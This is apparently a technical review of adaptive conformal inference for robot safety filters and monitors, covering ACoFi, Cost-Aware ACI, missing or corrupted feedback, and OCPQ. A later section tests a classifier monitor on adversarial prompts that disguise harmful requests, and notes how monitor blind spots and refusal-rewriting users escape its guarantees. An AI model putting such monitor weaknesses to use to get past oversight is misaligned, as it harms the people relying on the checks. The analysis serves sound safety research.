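Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with one fixed threshold per environment and with no filter. At the same $\varepsilon$, ACoFi is nearly always stricter than the fixed-threshold filter, so it should produce fewer unsafe steps even if adaptation contributes nothing. Testing a range of higher fixed thresholds would show whether one of them could match ACoFi's unsafe steps for the same use of the backup policy. It isn't obvious that one could, because stricter thresholds did not steadily reduce violations in the overtaking experiment of Tabbara and colleagues. Huriot and colleagues also discuss UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as failures, but they did not test it or any other way of adapting the margin.

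A study of cruise control includes the missing kind of comparison, though for a different filter. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated cars following a leader that brakes or stops and starts. They varied the following car's mass, the strength of its engine and brakes, and the slope of the road. Their filter uses several simple models of the car to predict its next state, and keeps the predicted gap and speed within limits by a margin. An episode counted as safe only if the actual gap stayed above 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel at every step.

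| Margin | Safe episodes out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned on separate episodes | 162 |
| Their own adaptive rule | 158 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 157 |
| Quantile of recent errors | 156 |

The tuned fixed margin did at least as well as any adaptive one. The difference between it and their own adaptive rule was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points worse to 0.6 points better for the adaptive rule, so the study does not settle which is superior. In a larger comparison of 2,400 episodes, where the fixed margin had its default value instead of a tuned one, the adaptive rule was safe in 94.3% of episodes and the fixed one in 88.9%. An adaptive method can thus look clearly better than a fixed margin that nobody has tuned. (Their adaptive rule also changes which models of the car it considers, so the margin may not explain the whole gap.)

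Zhou and colleagues also raised the coverage of adaptive conformal inference from 84.3% to 90.8% by never letting the margin fall below its initial value, but the number of safe episodes did not change. The long-run bound did not apply to their version even without this minimum margin, because it restricted the working level to between 0.01 and 0.5 and used a fixed set of 500 scores.

*When World Models Lie*, from September 2026, used ACoFi as a baseline in an experiment where a Dubins car entered a slippery zone that multiplied its speed by 1.5. This error always pointed the same way, unlike the zero-average noise in ACoFi's original experiment. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the learned value at the next state was no lower than the network had predicted. The threshold therefore did not rise, and the car hit an obstacle.

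The same researchers also tested ACoFi on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 20 recorded movements that had failed and 20 that had succeeded, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. Under conditions like those in training, every filter prevented a substantial number. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and a latent filter without adaptation both prevented very few. When camera images arrived ten steps late, ACoFi's score stayed low throughout the replay they examined in detail.

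They designed these tests to expose weaknesses in existing filters and show the advantages of their own, which measures the world model's prediction errors directly. Even so, the slippery-road test contradicts an assumption that Huriot and colleagues state explicitly, that errors in the learned value during deployment go together with changes in real safety. The car became less safe on that road, but the network's estimates still agreed with one another.

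## What the filter's guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The crash on the slippery road did not violate ACoFi's guarantee. The theorem holds whatever happens, because it compares the network's predictions with the network's own estimates one step later. A real obstacle affects that comparison only through the failure function $l$. Huriot and colleagues state several of the guarantee's limits. Others can be derived from the published algorithm with short calculations that their paper does not include.

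### When a hazard produces no error

Most latent filters, including that of Seo and colleagues, learn $l$ from data, just as they learn $V$. Suppose a robot with such a filter meets a glass door, and its training data contained none. If the encoder ignores the glass, $l$ and $V$ have the same values as in an open corridor. A network that learned open corridors well then satisfies

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\min\{\,l_t,\ V(s_{t+1})\,\} = R_t ,$$

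because training fits $Q$ to exactly this target. The score is zero, so the algorithm records a cover and raises the working level. With $l$ and $V$ both at 10, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prediction and the target are both 10. Once the margin is zero, the threshold is about 0.3, and the filter lets the robot drive into the door. Even the collision counts as a covered step unless $l$ or $V$ registers it.

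The network can also be wrong in familiar scenes without producing large scores. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a value is a discounted sum of future rewards. If a network rates every action 1 too high, the error appears in both the prediction and the target and mostly cancels, leaving a gap of only 0.01 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the errors are the same size but randomly positive or negative, the average gap is 1. An average gap of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

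Fujimoto and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments. They trained networks on a million steps recorded from the policy whose value they wanted to estimate. Networks trained to minimise the gap directly had smaller gaps but larger value errors than networks trained by the usual iterative method.

Safety values use a minimum instead of a sum, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose the network rates every state and action too high by $b$. If the next learned value is still below the present distance $l_t$, as it usually is on the way towards an obstacle, the target is too high by $\gamma b$, and

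$$S_t = b - \gamma b = (1-\gamma)\,b .$$

At $\gamma = 0.98$, an overestimate of 5 metres produces a score of 10 centimetres. The algorithm may count many misses on such an approach, but its finite margins come from these scores, so those margins are about fifty times too small.

### What a measured distance adds

A true measurement of $l$, available in both of the original ACoFi experiments, gives some protection because the target cannot exceed $l_t$. The score is therefore at least $Q(s_t,a_t) - l_t$. If the network predicts a value of 8 metres and an obstacle is 6 metres away, the score is at least 2 metres, whatever the network estimates next.

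This check starts to work only when the obstacle is closer than the predicted value, which can be late. For example, a car might move one metre per step towards an obstacle that $V$ ignores, with a predicted value of 8 metres throughout. Its history contains 500 scores of zero, its working level starts at 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.05$. It records misses at 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 metres. The fifth miss lowers the level to zero, which makes the margin infinite, so the backup policy takes over 2 metres from the obstacle. But the backup policy picks its actions with the same $Q$, so the obstacle doesn't affect its steering.

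Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value go together with changes in true safety. This is plausible if the network evaluates states correctly and the shift only makes the machine arrive in worse states than expected. Their noisy Dubins car fits that description well, because extra speed or a wrong turn affected the car's position at the next step and the simulator measured the distance correctly.

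Worn brakes are a harder case because they have no effect until somebody brakes. Suppose the cart from the introduction has a network that is exact for good brakes, and there is no discounting. The cart is 8 metres from the wall and travels at 3 m/s. With worn brakes it needs 7.5 metres to stop, so it must brake now. The task policy coasts instead. The network predicts a value of $5 - 3 = 2$ metres for this action, so the filter allows it. One second later the cart is 5 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, exactly as predicted, so the score is zero even though a crash is now unavoidable.

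The backup policy then brakes. The network predicts that the cart will be 3 metres away at 2 m/s, where the learned value is again 2. The cart is actually 2.5 metres away at 2.5 m/s, where the learned value is 0.5, so the algorithm records its first miss, with a score of 1.5 metres. The error does indicate danger, as assumed, but it appears two seconds after the decision that made the crash unavoidable.

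The slippery-road test in *When World Models Lie* differed from ACoFi's original experiments in both its dynamics and its failure function $l$. In the slippery-road test, $l$ was a classifier trained on images labelled −1 for a collision and 1 otherwise, so it did not measure distance to the obstacle. This may explain some of ACoFi's failure. With a true distance, the score would have turned positive once the obstacle was closer than the predicted value, though perhaps too late to help.

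### Checking the world model instead

*When World Models Lie* proposes a filter that measures a different error. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the encoder infers the actual one from the new camera image. The score is the distance between the two. Adaptive conformal inference turns past scores into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest learned value it finds. On the slippery road, the score rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

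The filter's guarantee limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often failures occur. A separate calibration on whole runs caps the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. With the cap, the bound on the error rate is the target rate plus a second allowance. For the settings used on the real robot arm, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 75% that errors exceed the radius on no more than about 45% of steps in the long run. The theorem assumes that runs in use are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can violate this assumption. The paper describes the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

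This filter would also fail on the glass door. If the encoder does not represent the glass, the predicted and inferred latent states match, and no margin, adaptive or fixed, can distinguish a scene with the door from one without it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves that a second encoder can recover only information that the camera image contains.

### Task steps can have a higher error rate

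Huriot and colleagues also state a stronger form of their corollary, that the learned value stays at or above $\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the steps taken under the task policy. This does not follow from the theorem, because its average also includes the steps taken under the backup policy.

In the CarGoal experiment at $\alpha = 0.2$, the backup policy drove for about 424 of every 1,000 steps. The theorem allows about 200 misses per 1,000 steps, plus a small allowance for the start of the run. If all 200 fell on the other 576 steps, when the task policy drove, the miss rate there would be about 35%. In general, if the task policy drives for a share $f$ of the run, its miss rate can be as high as $\alpha/f$, capped at 100%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ in the same experiment, the limit is 89%. For the Dubins car with both disturbances, it is only 21%, because the backup policy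 rarely drove.

A repeating five-step pattern shows how badly the stronger form can fail. Suppose that a task action produces a miss and takes the learned value below $\varepsilon$. The backup policy then drives for four steps without a miss, restores the value, and returns control to the task policy, and the pattern repeats. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each of the other steps raises it by 0.01, so the level ends where it began. The overall miss rate is exactly 20%, but every task action violates the constraint.

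The CarGoal results were much better than the counterexample. At $\alpha = 0.2$, only 36 of 1,000 steps were unsafe according to the learned value, so even if task actions had caused all of them, about 6% of task steps would have been unsafe. But the counterexample shows that the theorem does not guarantee a low rate for task actions, and an engineer who needs that guarantee has to obtain it some other way.

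One option is to update the level only after task steps. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) uses the same idea for rounds without feedback. It leaves the level unchanged on those rounds and applies the sum from 2021 to the others, which gives the miss rate among rounds with feedback. For ACoFi with $N$ task steps, the matching bound would be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{task steps}} \text{err}_t \ \le\ \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}{\lambda N}.$$

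However, this change can leave the backup policy in control for the rest of the run. Five misses in a row lower the level from 0.2 to zero, which makes the margin infinite, and no task action can pass an infinite margin. The level updates only on task steps, so it stays at zero. Letting the level rise while the margin is infinite would allow the task policy to act again, but the average would again include steps on which the task policy was not in control.

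### A quiet period delays the response

A zero margin in ACoFi does not necessarily cause a miss, so the working level can rise far above 1 during a period with few misses, and Huriot and colleagues' algorithm listing does not cap it. They interpret a level above 1 as a sign that the safety estimate is currently accurate and the filter can interfere less. But the level reflects past accuracy, so after a long accurate period the filter takes longer to respond to a change.

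The length of the delay follows from the update rule. Suppose a run starts with $\alpha_1 = \alpha$ and has $n$ steps without an overestimate, so every score is zero. The dynamics then change, and every step is a miss. After $m$ misses, the level and the share of positive scores in the history are

$$\alpha_t = \alpha + \lambda\,[\,n\alpha - m(1-\alpha)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

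The margin stays at zero until the level falls to about the share of positive scores. Both quantities equal $\alpha$ when

$$m = \frac{n\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

so this is where the margin first rises. With $n = 500$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, it takes 125 misses in a row. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to be wrong for 12.5 seconds.

The result does not depend on the step size $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the level faster after the change, but it also raises the level faster during the quiet period, and the two effects cancel. A filter that never changed its level would also miss 125 times. Using only recent scores would help little, because the margin is zero whenever the level is above 1, regardless of the score history. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the level is 5.2 after the quiet period, and it takes 105 misses to bring it down to 1.

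Capping the level removes most of the delay. The table gives the number of consecutive misses before the margin rises above zero, for $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Quiet steps | No cap | Level capped at 1 | Level capped at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 500 | 125 | 24 | 5 |
| 6,000 | 1,500 | 25 | 5 |

The upper bound on misses survives the cap. With a cap at 1, the update becomes

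$$\alpha_{t+1} = \min\{\,1,\ \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)\,\} \ \le\ \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Summing these inequalities gives the same limit on total misses as before, because the lowest possible level has not changed. At these settings, the cap also limits any window to 20 misses beyond its target number. Without a cap, the limit after 500 quiet steps is 104.

A cap at the target rate is stricter still, and the long-run bound also holds for it. But successful coverage in a quiet period no longer offsets later misses, so the actual miss rate may stay well below $\alpha$ and the backup policy may be in control more than necessary.

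Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adaptation over from one task to the next when the tasks share a source of uncertainty, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. Ten quiet runs of 600 steps would then leave the level at 60.2, as in the last row of the table. If conditions changed after that, the margin could stay at zero for more than two full runs.

The problem is less severe because ACoFi, even with a margin of zero, is at least as strict as the fixed rule wherever $l$ is at least $\varepsilon$. A network with small random errors might also overestimate on half of all steps, which would keep the level low. In Huriot and colleagues' plot of a Dubins run with both disturbances, the lower bound is sometimes minus infinity, so the level was close to zero then. They do not report how the level changed over whole runs.

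### Two policies in one history

Keeping a single score history for both policies also affects the margin. Suppose that the network never overestimates the backup policy's actions but often overestimates the task policy's, and that the backup policy drives for 42.4% of steps, as in CarGoal at $\alpha = 0.2$. The backup policy's scores are then all zero and fill the lowest 42.4% of the history. The 80% quantile of the whole history is only the 65% quantile of the task policy's scores, since $(0.80 - 0.424)/0.576 = 0.65$. About 35% of task steps are therefore misses. This is the same rate as in the counterexample, but it arises without a contrived sequence of events, because the network predicts one policy better than the other.

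When the backup policy is in control, it always takes the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates. Each miss on a backup step lowers the level and usually raises the margin, which makes it harder for the task policy to regain control.

Separate histories, with a margin computed only from task steps, would correct the quantile. They would not show whether the backup policy is safe.

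Huriot and colleagues describe the policy only as the safest that the learned value can offer, and they aim to decide when to use it. They also argue that early violations are useful because these errors make the filter more cautious. This is true when the machine can recover from the violation, but it does not help a cart whose first miss comes when a crash is already unavoidable.

Tabbara and colleagues calibrated offline, where they could at least compare the learned value with what the backup policy achieved in simulation. During deployment, ACoFi gets data on the backup policy only from the steps where that policy takes control, and even then it compares one learned estimate with the next.

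A formal guarantee for the whole filter would need a stronger condition. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* calls a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a set of failure-free states that it never leaves. For the cart, that set could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. The paper proves that, in a deterministic system, a backup policy starting in a recoverable state remains in recoverable states. Only an accepted task action can then lead out of them, so a limit on accepted hazards also limits the risk of leaving.

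A change in dynamics can shrink the set of recoverable states, as worn brakes do for the cart. Even an infinite margin cannot make the lost states recoverable again.

The table lists what ACoFi, as published, promises if the dynamics change during a run.

| Statement | Promised? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run miss rate over all steps is at most $\alpha$ | Yes | An infinite margin rules out further misses |
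| The next learned value is at or above its lower bound on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all steps, in the long run | Yes | Every failure of the bound is a miss |
| Task actions take the learned value below $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of all steps, in the long run | Yes | The filter accepts a task action only if its lower bound is at least $\varepsilon$ |
| The same limit holds as a share of task steps | No | Covers on backup steps can offset misses on task steps |
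| The margin rises soon after misses begin | No | The delay grows with the length of the quiet period, unless the level has a cap |
| Misses begin when the machine becomes less safe | No | The prediction and its target can share the same error |
| The backup policy avoids failure | No | Nobody has certified it for the old dynamics or the new |
| Collisions occur on at most a share $\alpha$ of steps | No | The theorem concerns learned values |

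## 2026: how severe the errors are, and outcomes nobody observes

The 2021 update depends only on whether the last set missed the outcome, so a slight miss and a disastrous one lower the working level equally. If the outcome is never observed, the algorithm cannot update. Papers from 2026 add a measure of harm to the update and show what can still be guaranteed when reports of the outcome are late, missing or false.

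### Weighting a miss by its harm

*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls the first defect "severity-blindness". Its method, Cost-Aware ACI, needs a failure function $l$ that the engineer knows and the machine can measure at every step, such as the distance to a wall. A learned model $\hat l(s,a)$ predicts the value of $l$ one step after action $a$. Each step then goes as follows:

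1. Among the actions with $\hat l(s_t,a) \ge q_t$, the controller picks the best one for its task.
2. The machine acts, measures $l(s_{t+1})$, and scores the prediction by its absolute error, $S_t = |\,l(s_{t+1}) - \hat l(s_t,a_t)\,|$. The step is a miss if $S_t > q_t$.
3. The algorithm computes a cost $c_t$. This is zero if $l(s_{t+1}) \ge 0$, and otherwise a number up to 1 that reflects how bad the violation was.
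4. It updates the working level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,\big(\alpha - \text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t)\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight given to harm, and $\beta = 0$ gives the 2021 rule. The three possible cases below use $\lambda = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$.

| Outcome | Change in level | Value | Covers needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | $+\lambda\alpha$ | +0.005 | n/a |
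| Harmless miss | $-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ | −0.045 | 9 |
| Harmful miss with cost 0.8 | $-\lambda(1-\alpha+\beta c_t)$ | −0.245 | 49 |

A single harmful miss lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.145, and the margin then stays at its maximum for the next 29 steps. The score is an absolute error, so harmless misses include steps on which the machine was safer than the model predicted.

Earlier methods for controlling general losses could keep the average harm near a target, but each caution parameter controlled only one average. Wu and colleagues limit both the frequency and the severity of violations using a single level.

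### Two limits from one budget

Summing the updates, as in 2021, shows that the average of $\text{err}_t(1+\beta c_t)$ converges to $\alpha$. Suppose the machine enters a failure state, so $l(s_{t+1}) < 0$. The controller had accepted the action because $\hat l(s_t,a_t)$ was at least $q_t$, so the prediction was too high by more than $q_t$, and the step was a miss. Every violation is therefore a miss, which gives

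$$\text{long-run share of violations} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{long-run average cost} \le \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Both limits share the same error allowance, so the miss rate settles at $\alpha/(1+\beta\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average severity of a miss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, the miss rate is 6.7% when the average severity is 0.1 and 2% when it is 0.8.

The cost limit is still an average, so it does not rule out a disaster. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.01$ and, for three of the four systems, $\beta = 100$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, summing the updates then shows that the average cost over 10,000 steps is at most about 0.0011, which allows as many as ten maximum-cost violations.

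### What the proof asks of the machine

ACoFi checks its predictions partly against another learned estimate, whereas Cost-Aware ACI checks its predictions against a measurement. The same model error therefore cannot affect both the prediction and the check in Cost-Aware ACI. The measurement is available because the model predicts only one step ahead, and the value of $l$ at that step soon becomes known.

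Because the horizon is short, the controller can accept an action when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose the cart from the introduction is two metres from the wall, moving at 3 m/s. If it brakes, it will be exactly at the wall after one second, where $l = 0$, so with a margin of zero the controller accepts the action. A second later the cart goes through the wall whatever it does. The safety value of the starting state was already −1, but $l$ doesn't reflect that. An engineer could build the stopping distance into $l$, but would need to know how good the brakes are.

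Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their proof assumes a known failure function and bounded errors and costs. It also requires that, in every state the system can reach, some action satisfies $\hat l(s_t,a) \ge q_t$. They argue that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering ensures that such an action exists. This is demanding because the margin equals the largest possible error when the level is negative. In a corridor four metres wide, for example, no position is more than two metres from a wall, so if the model could be wrong by three metres, no action would satisfy the condition.

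When no action is permitted, a violation can occur without a miss. If the model correctly predicts that the cart will end up a metre beyond the wall, its error is zero. The algorithm then records a cover and raises the level during the crash, however severe the violation is.

### Fewer violations, but hardly milder ones

The experiments simulated four systems: a Van der Pol oscillator, a pendulum, a car in a valley and a six-variable Lorenz system. Hidden parameters changed during each run of 10,000 steps, and the task always rewarded leaving the permitted region. The car, for example, had to go as fast as possible while its engine slowly weakened, and the failure function limited its speed and position. With the margin fixed at zero, violation rates were very high on all four systems. Cost-Aware ACI had fewer and less severe violations than the 2021 update on every system, with a small loss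 in task performance.

For the car, results at three of the six target rates were as follows. A lower task cost means better performance.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Steps in violation | Average cost | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 update | 0.5 | 23.37% | 0.0208 | −0.00217 |
| 2021 update | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −0.00206 |
| 2021 update | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −0.00194 |
| Cost-Aware ACI | 0.5 | 4.85% | 0.0041 | −0.00202 |
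| Cost-Aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −0.00191 |
| Cost-Aware ACI | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.0001 | −0.00188 |

At equal $\alpha$, Cost-Aware ACI does much better than the 2021 update, but it is also more cautious, because its extra loss pushes its miss rate below $\alpha$. The 2021 update at $\alpha = 0.01$ did better than Cost-Aware ACI at $\alpha = 0.1$ in all three columns, so much of the advantage might be available by running the 2021 update with a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the average cost per violation was 0.063 under the 2021 update and 0.052 under Cost-Aware ACI, so most of the reduction in cost came from having fewer violations. These figures come from one random seed.

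The cost guarantee is a real gain over the 2021 update. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 100$, it limits the long-run average cost to at most 0.001, and the car's average was 0.0008. The 2021 update has no such guarantee, and its average was nearly four times the limit. Its users would have to find a suitable $\alpha$ by trial.

The other argument for weighting by harm is faster recovery. In an excerpt from the oscillator runs at $\alpha = 0.5$, a change in the dynamics pushed the system out of the permitted region under both methods. Cost-Aware ACI recovered after one violation, and the 2021 update after ten.

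### Why unseen misses leave no trace

Weighting errors by harm makes the algorithm depend even more on feedback, because it needs to receive how severe each error was as well as whether one occurred. In many applications, this information doesn't arrive every round. For example, a robot may lose its camera for a few seconds, or a company may have people check only a sample of what its software monitor let through.

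Suppose outcomes arrive on a share $p$ of rounds, and the miss rate on those rounds is $m$. The recorded data would be the same whether each unrevealed round was a cover or a miss, so the overall miss rate can be anywhere from $pm$ to $pm + (1-p)$. If a fifth of outcomes arrive and a tenth of those are misses, the overall rate lies between 2% and 82%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* proves that no method that avoids empty and all-inclusive sets can narrow this range, however long it runs.

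Extending the guarantee from the revealed rounds to all rounds requires an assumption, usually that every outcome has the same chance of being revealed, whatever it is and whether or not the set covered it. The revealed rounds are then a fair sample of the rest. If the assumption fails, the miss rate over all rounds can be off by as much as $(1-p)(1-\alpha)$, or 72 percentage points in the example.

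Safety systems tend to violate this assumption in the worst way, by leaving their own errors unobserved. If reviewers read only the messages that a monitor flagged, a harmful message that it passed is never recorded as a miss. When a filter blocks an action, nobody observes what the action would have done. The panel-data paper simulated outcomes whose arrival depended on their values. Its method was robust in those simulations, but no theorem covers such cases.

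That method uses other units whose outcomes are known, such as other stocks or, in principle, other robots in a fleet. It computes each threshold from these peers' latest errors, giving more weight to peers with a similar history, and adjusts the level only when the target unit's own outcome is observed. In one test, it predicted hourly returns of US stocks, with a fifth of the outcomes revealed and a coverage target of 90%. The table shows average coverage for the worst-covered tenth of the stocks.

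| Method | Coverage, worst tenth |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 63.6% |
| Peer weights only | 77.2% |
| Level updates only | 81.3% |
| Both | 84.8% |

Peer weights help from the first round, and level updates help more as outcomes accumulate.

The method also avoids infinite sets, which planners cannot use. When the level falls too low, it uses the largest peer error as the threshold. The resulting set can miss, so the 2021 proof no longer applies. The guarantee now depends on the assumption that this widest set's miss probability is below $\alpha$ by some fixed amount, whatever happened before. With 500 peers that behave like the target robot, that probability is about 0.2%. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the average miss probability over 10,000 rounds is then at most 0.6 percentage points above $\alpha$ when a random fifth of outcomes are observed, and at most 0.1 points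 above when all of them are. A robot with worn brakes whose peers have good brakes would not meet the assumption.

### Late, partial and false reports

Late outcomes are less harmful than missing ones, because the algorithm eventually receives every outcome. El Halabi and Brandt showed that with a fixed delay the miss rate still converges, but more slowly. Their analysis assumes that the system can track every prediction whose outcome is pending. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) drops that assumption and limits how many pending outcomes the system can track at once. Feedback that arrives immediately or not at all is the special case in which the system can track only one.

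Some applications reveal the true answer only if the prediction set contained it. For example, a program might offer a short list of diagnoses, and the doctor picks the right one if it is there. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this case and aims for a miss rate that converges to at most $\alpha$ on any data. A miss is still visible because nobody picks anything, so the plain threshold update could run as usual. But methods that take quantiles of past scores would get quantiles that are too low, because they would never receive the scores of missed answers, which are the largest.

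False reports can be worse than none. Suppose a share $u$ of misses goes into the record as covers, and a share $v$ of covers as misses. The algorithm steers the recorded miss rate to $\alpha$, so the true rate $m$ satisfies

$$m(1-u) + (1-m)v = \alpha, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \frac{\alpha - v}{1-u-v}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, if every real miss is recorded correctly but 5% of covers are recorded as misses, the true miss rate settles at 5.3% and the sets are wider than the user asked for. If more than 10% of covers are recorded as misses, the recorded miss rate stays above the target even when every set is infinite, so the level falls without limit. A faulty collision sensor could disable a filtered robot this way, by leaving the backup policy permanently in control.

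Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of false reports, including deliberate ones, and propose two remedies. One uses known properties of the threshold to filter the reports. For example, a reported miss must be false if the set contained every possible outcome. The other compensates for the effect of false reports on the threshold. On real data, the two remedies brought coverage much closer to the target than the standard method did, with considerably smaller sets.

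### Giving up a prediction to get a label

In all of these settings, the algorithm at least sometimes learns something about the sets it issued. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider an algorithm that never does. In each round, it either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label, but not both. This describes a monitor that handles most cases alone and passes a few to a person, who labels them, while nobody checks the rest.

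Their method, Online Conformal Prediction with Queries (OCPQ), works with a classifier that gives each possible label a probability. A threshold $m$ between 0 and 1 determines the set, which contains every label whose probability is within $m$ of the highest. At $m = 0$ this is normally the top label alone, and at $m = 1$ it is every label. The user supplies a short list of thresholds and a coverage parameter $b$. The algorithm gives each threshold a reward for each round:

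$$R(m) = \begin{cases} 1 - m(1-b) & \text{if the set at threshold } m \text{ contains the true label},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Small thresholds earn more when they cover, and the full set always earns exactly $b$.

With probability $p$, the algorithm asks for a label, which shows what every threshold would have earned in that round. Each threshold's running total then changes by $1 - (1-R(m))/p$. In all other rounds, every total rises by 1. This looks odd, but on average it is exactly right, since

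$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\left(1 - \frac{1-R(m)}{p}\right) = R(m).$$

At $p = 0.05$, a threshold that would always miss earns a reward of 1 in 19 out of 20 rounds and loses 19 in the other, so its average reward is zero. The algorithm makes each prediction by drawing a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with high total rewards.

The coverage guarantee follows from a bound on regret, the gap between the algorithm's total reward and that of the best single threshold. The full set earns $b$ in every round, so the best threshold earns at least $bT$ in $T$ rounds. If the algorithm's regret is at most $N$, it earns at least $bT - N$. It never earns more than 1 in a round, and it earns that only by covering, so it must have covered in at least $bT - N$ rounds. Skalse and colleagues show that with $p = T^{-1/3}$ and $M$ thresholds,

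$$\text{expected coverage} \ \ge\ b - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

Rounds spent on labels count as misses here. For six thresholds, the formula gives these values.

| Rounds | Share spent on labels | Labels | Guaranteed shortfall from $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 37 points |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 17 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 3.7 points |

The 2021 bound, with a label every round and $\lambda = 0.005$, is under two points after 10,000 rounds. Part of this difference is unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the worst-case regret grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$ under these rules, and that choosing when to ask for a label does not improve the worst case. Late labels have a relatively small effect. If they arrive up to ten rounds late, running ten interleaved copies roughly doubles the shortfall.

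A more serious restriction is that OCPQ's guarantee requires the whole data stream to be fixed before the algorithm starts. An opponent who knows the classifier and the algorithm may choose the worst possible stream, but may not react to what the algorithm does. The 2021 bound holds even against opponents who do react. OCPQ's guarantee would not apply to a robot's safety filter, because the robot's next state depends on its last action. It also would not cover a user who rewrites a request after each refusal.

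### A monitor for language-model prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on requests to a language model from the WildGuardMix data set, which contains plain prompts and adversarial ones, whose wording disguises what they ask for. The task was to sort each prompt into one of 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk, such as privacy violations and misinformation. They trained a small classifier, DistilBERT, on 10,719 plain prompts only. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 0.785 for plain prompts and 0.591 for adversarial ones.

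They ran the two kinds as separate streams of 8,584 and 6,404 prompts, each in ten random orders. The shift therefore came between training and use, not partway through a stream. OCPQ queried labels in about 5% of rounds. On the adversarial stream at $b = 0.75$, the choice of thresholds made a large difference.

| Thresholds | Average set size | Coverage | Coverage guaranteed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
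| 8 | 5.75 categories | 77.6% | 54% |
| 64 | 2.99 categories | 72.1% | 48% |

Coverage was well above the guarantee in both cases, and a finer list of thresholds roughly halved the size of the sets. Excluding the rounds used for labels, coverage with 64 thresholds was about 76%.

For comparison, Skalse and colleagues ran adaptive conformal inference with the true label after every prediction and a calibration set of 2,141 plain prompts. Its sets were smaller at similar coverage, as one would expect with twenty times as many labels, but they call the gap "surprisingly small". The result suggests that an operator could do without most labels, at least on a stream in random order, where a few hundred labels represent the rest well. In separate image-classification tests, the stream changed abruptly after its first third, and performance dropped but quickly recovered.

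Coverage of 14 categories is an imperfect measure of safety because it counts every miss equally, a problem Wu and colleagues raised about robots. When a request is dangerous, a set that contains only the wrong kind of harm counts as one miss, and so does a set that contains only "safe", though the first would still stop the request. A set of three categories that includes "safe" doesn't settle whether to stop the request.

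### Labels from another model, or none

An automated grader can supply a score every round, which avoids the shortage of labels. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue 4,000 prompts, and used a public classifier to rate the toxicity of each continuation. They sorted the prompts into four bands by the prompts' own toxicity and presented the bands in all 24 possible orders. The 90% quantile of the ratings was 0.004 in the mildest band and 0.583 in the most toxic.

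A threshold computed once at the start covered 86.7% of ratings, short of the 90% target, and missed 14.4% of them right after a change of band. Every method with an online update reached the overall target, as the 2021 bound requires. Opoku and Banahene prove that this bound is the same however a method weights its past scores, so long-run coverage could not show which weighting was best. Just after a change, their rule, which favours earlier prompts similar to the current one, missed 9.5% of ratings. Plain adaptive conformal inference missed 10.0% with a short window and did as well as their rule with a longer one.

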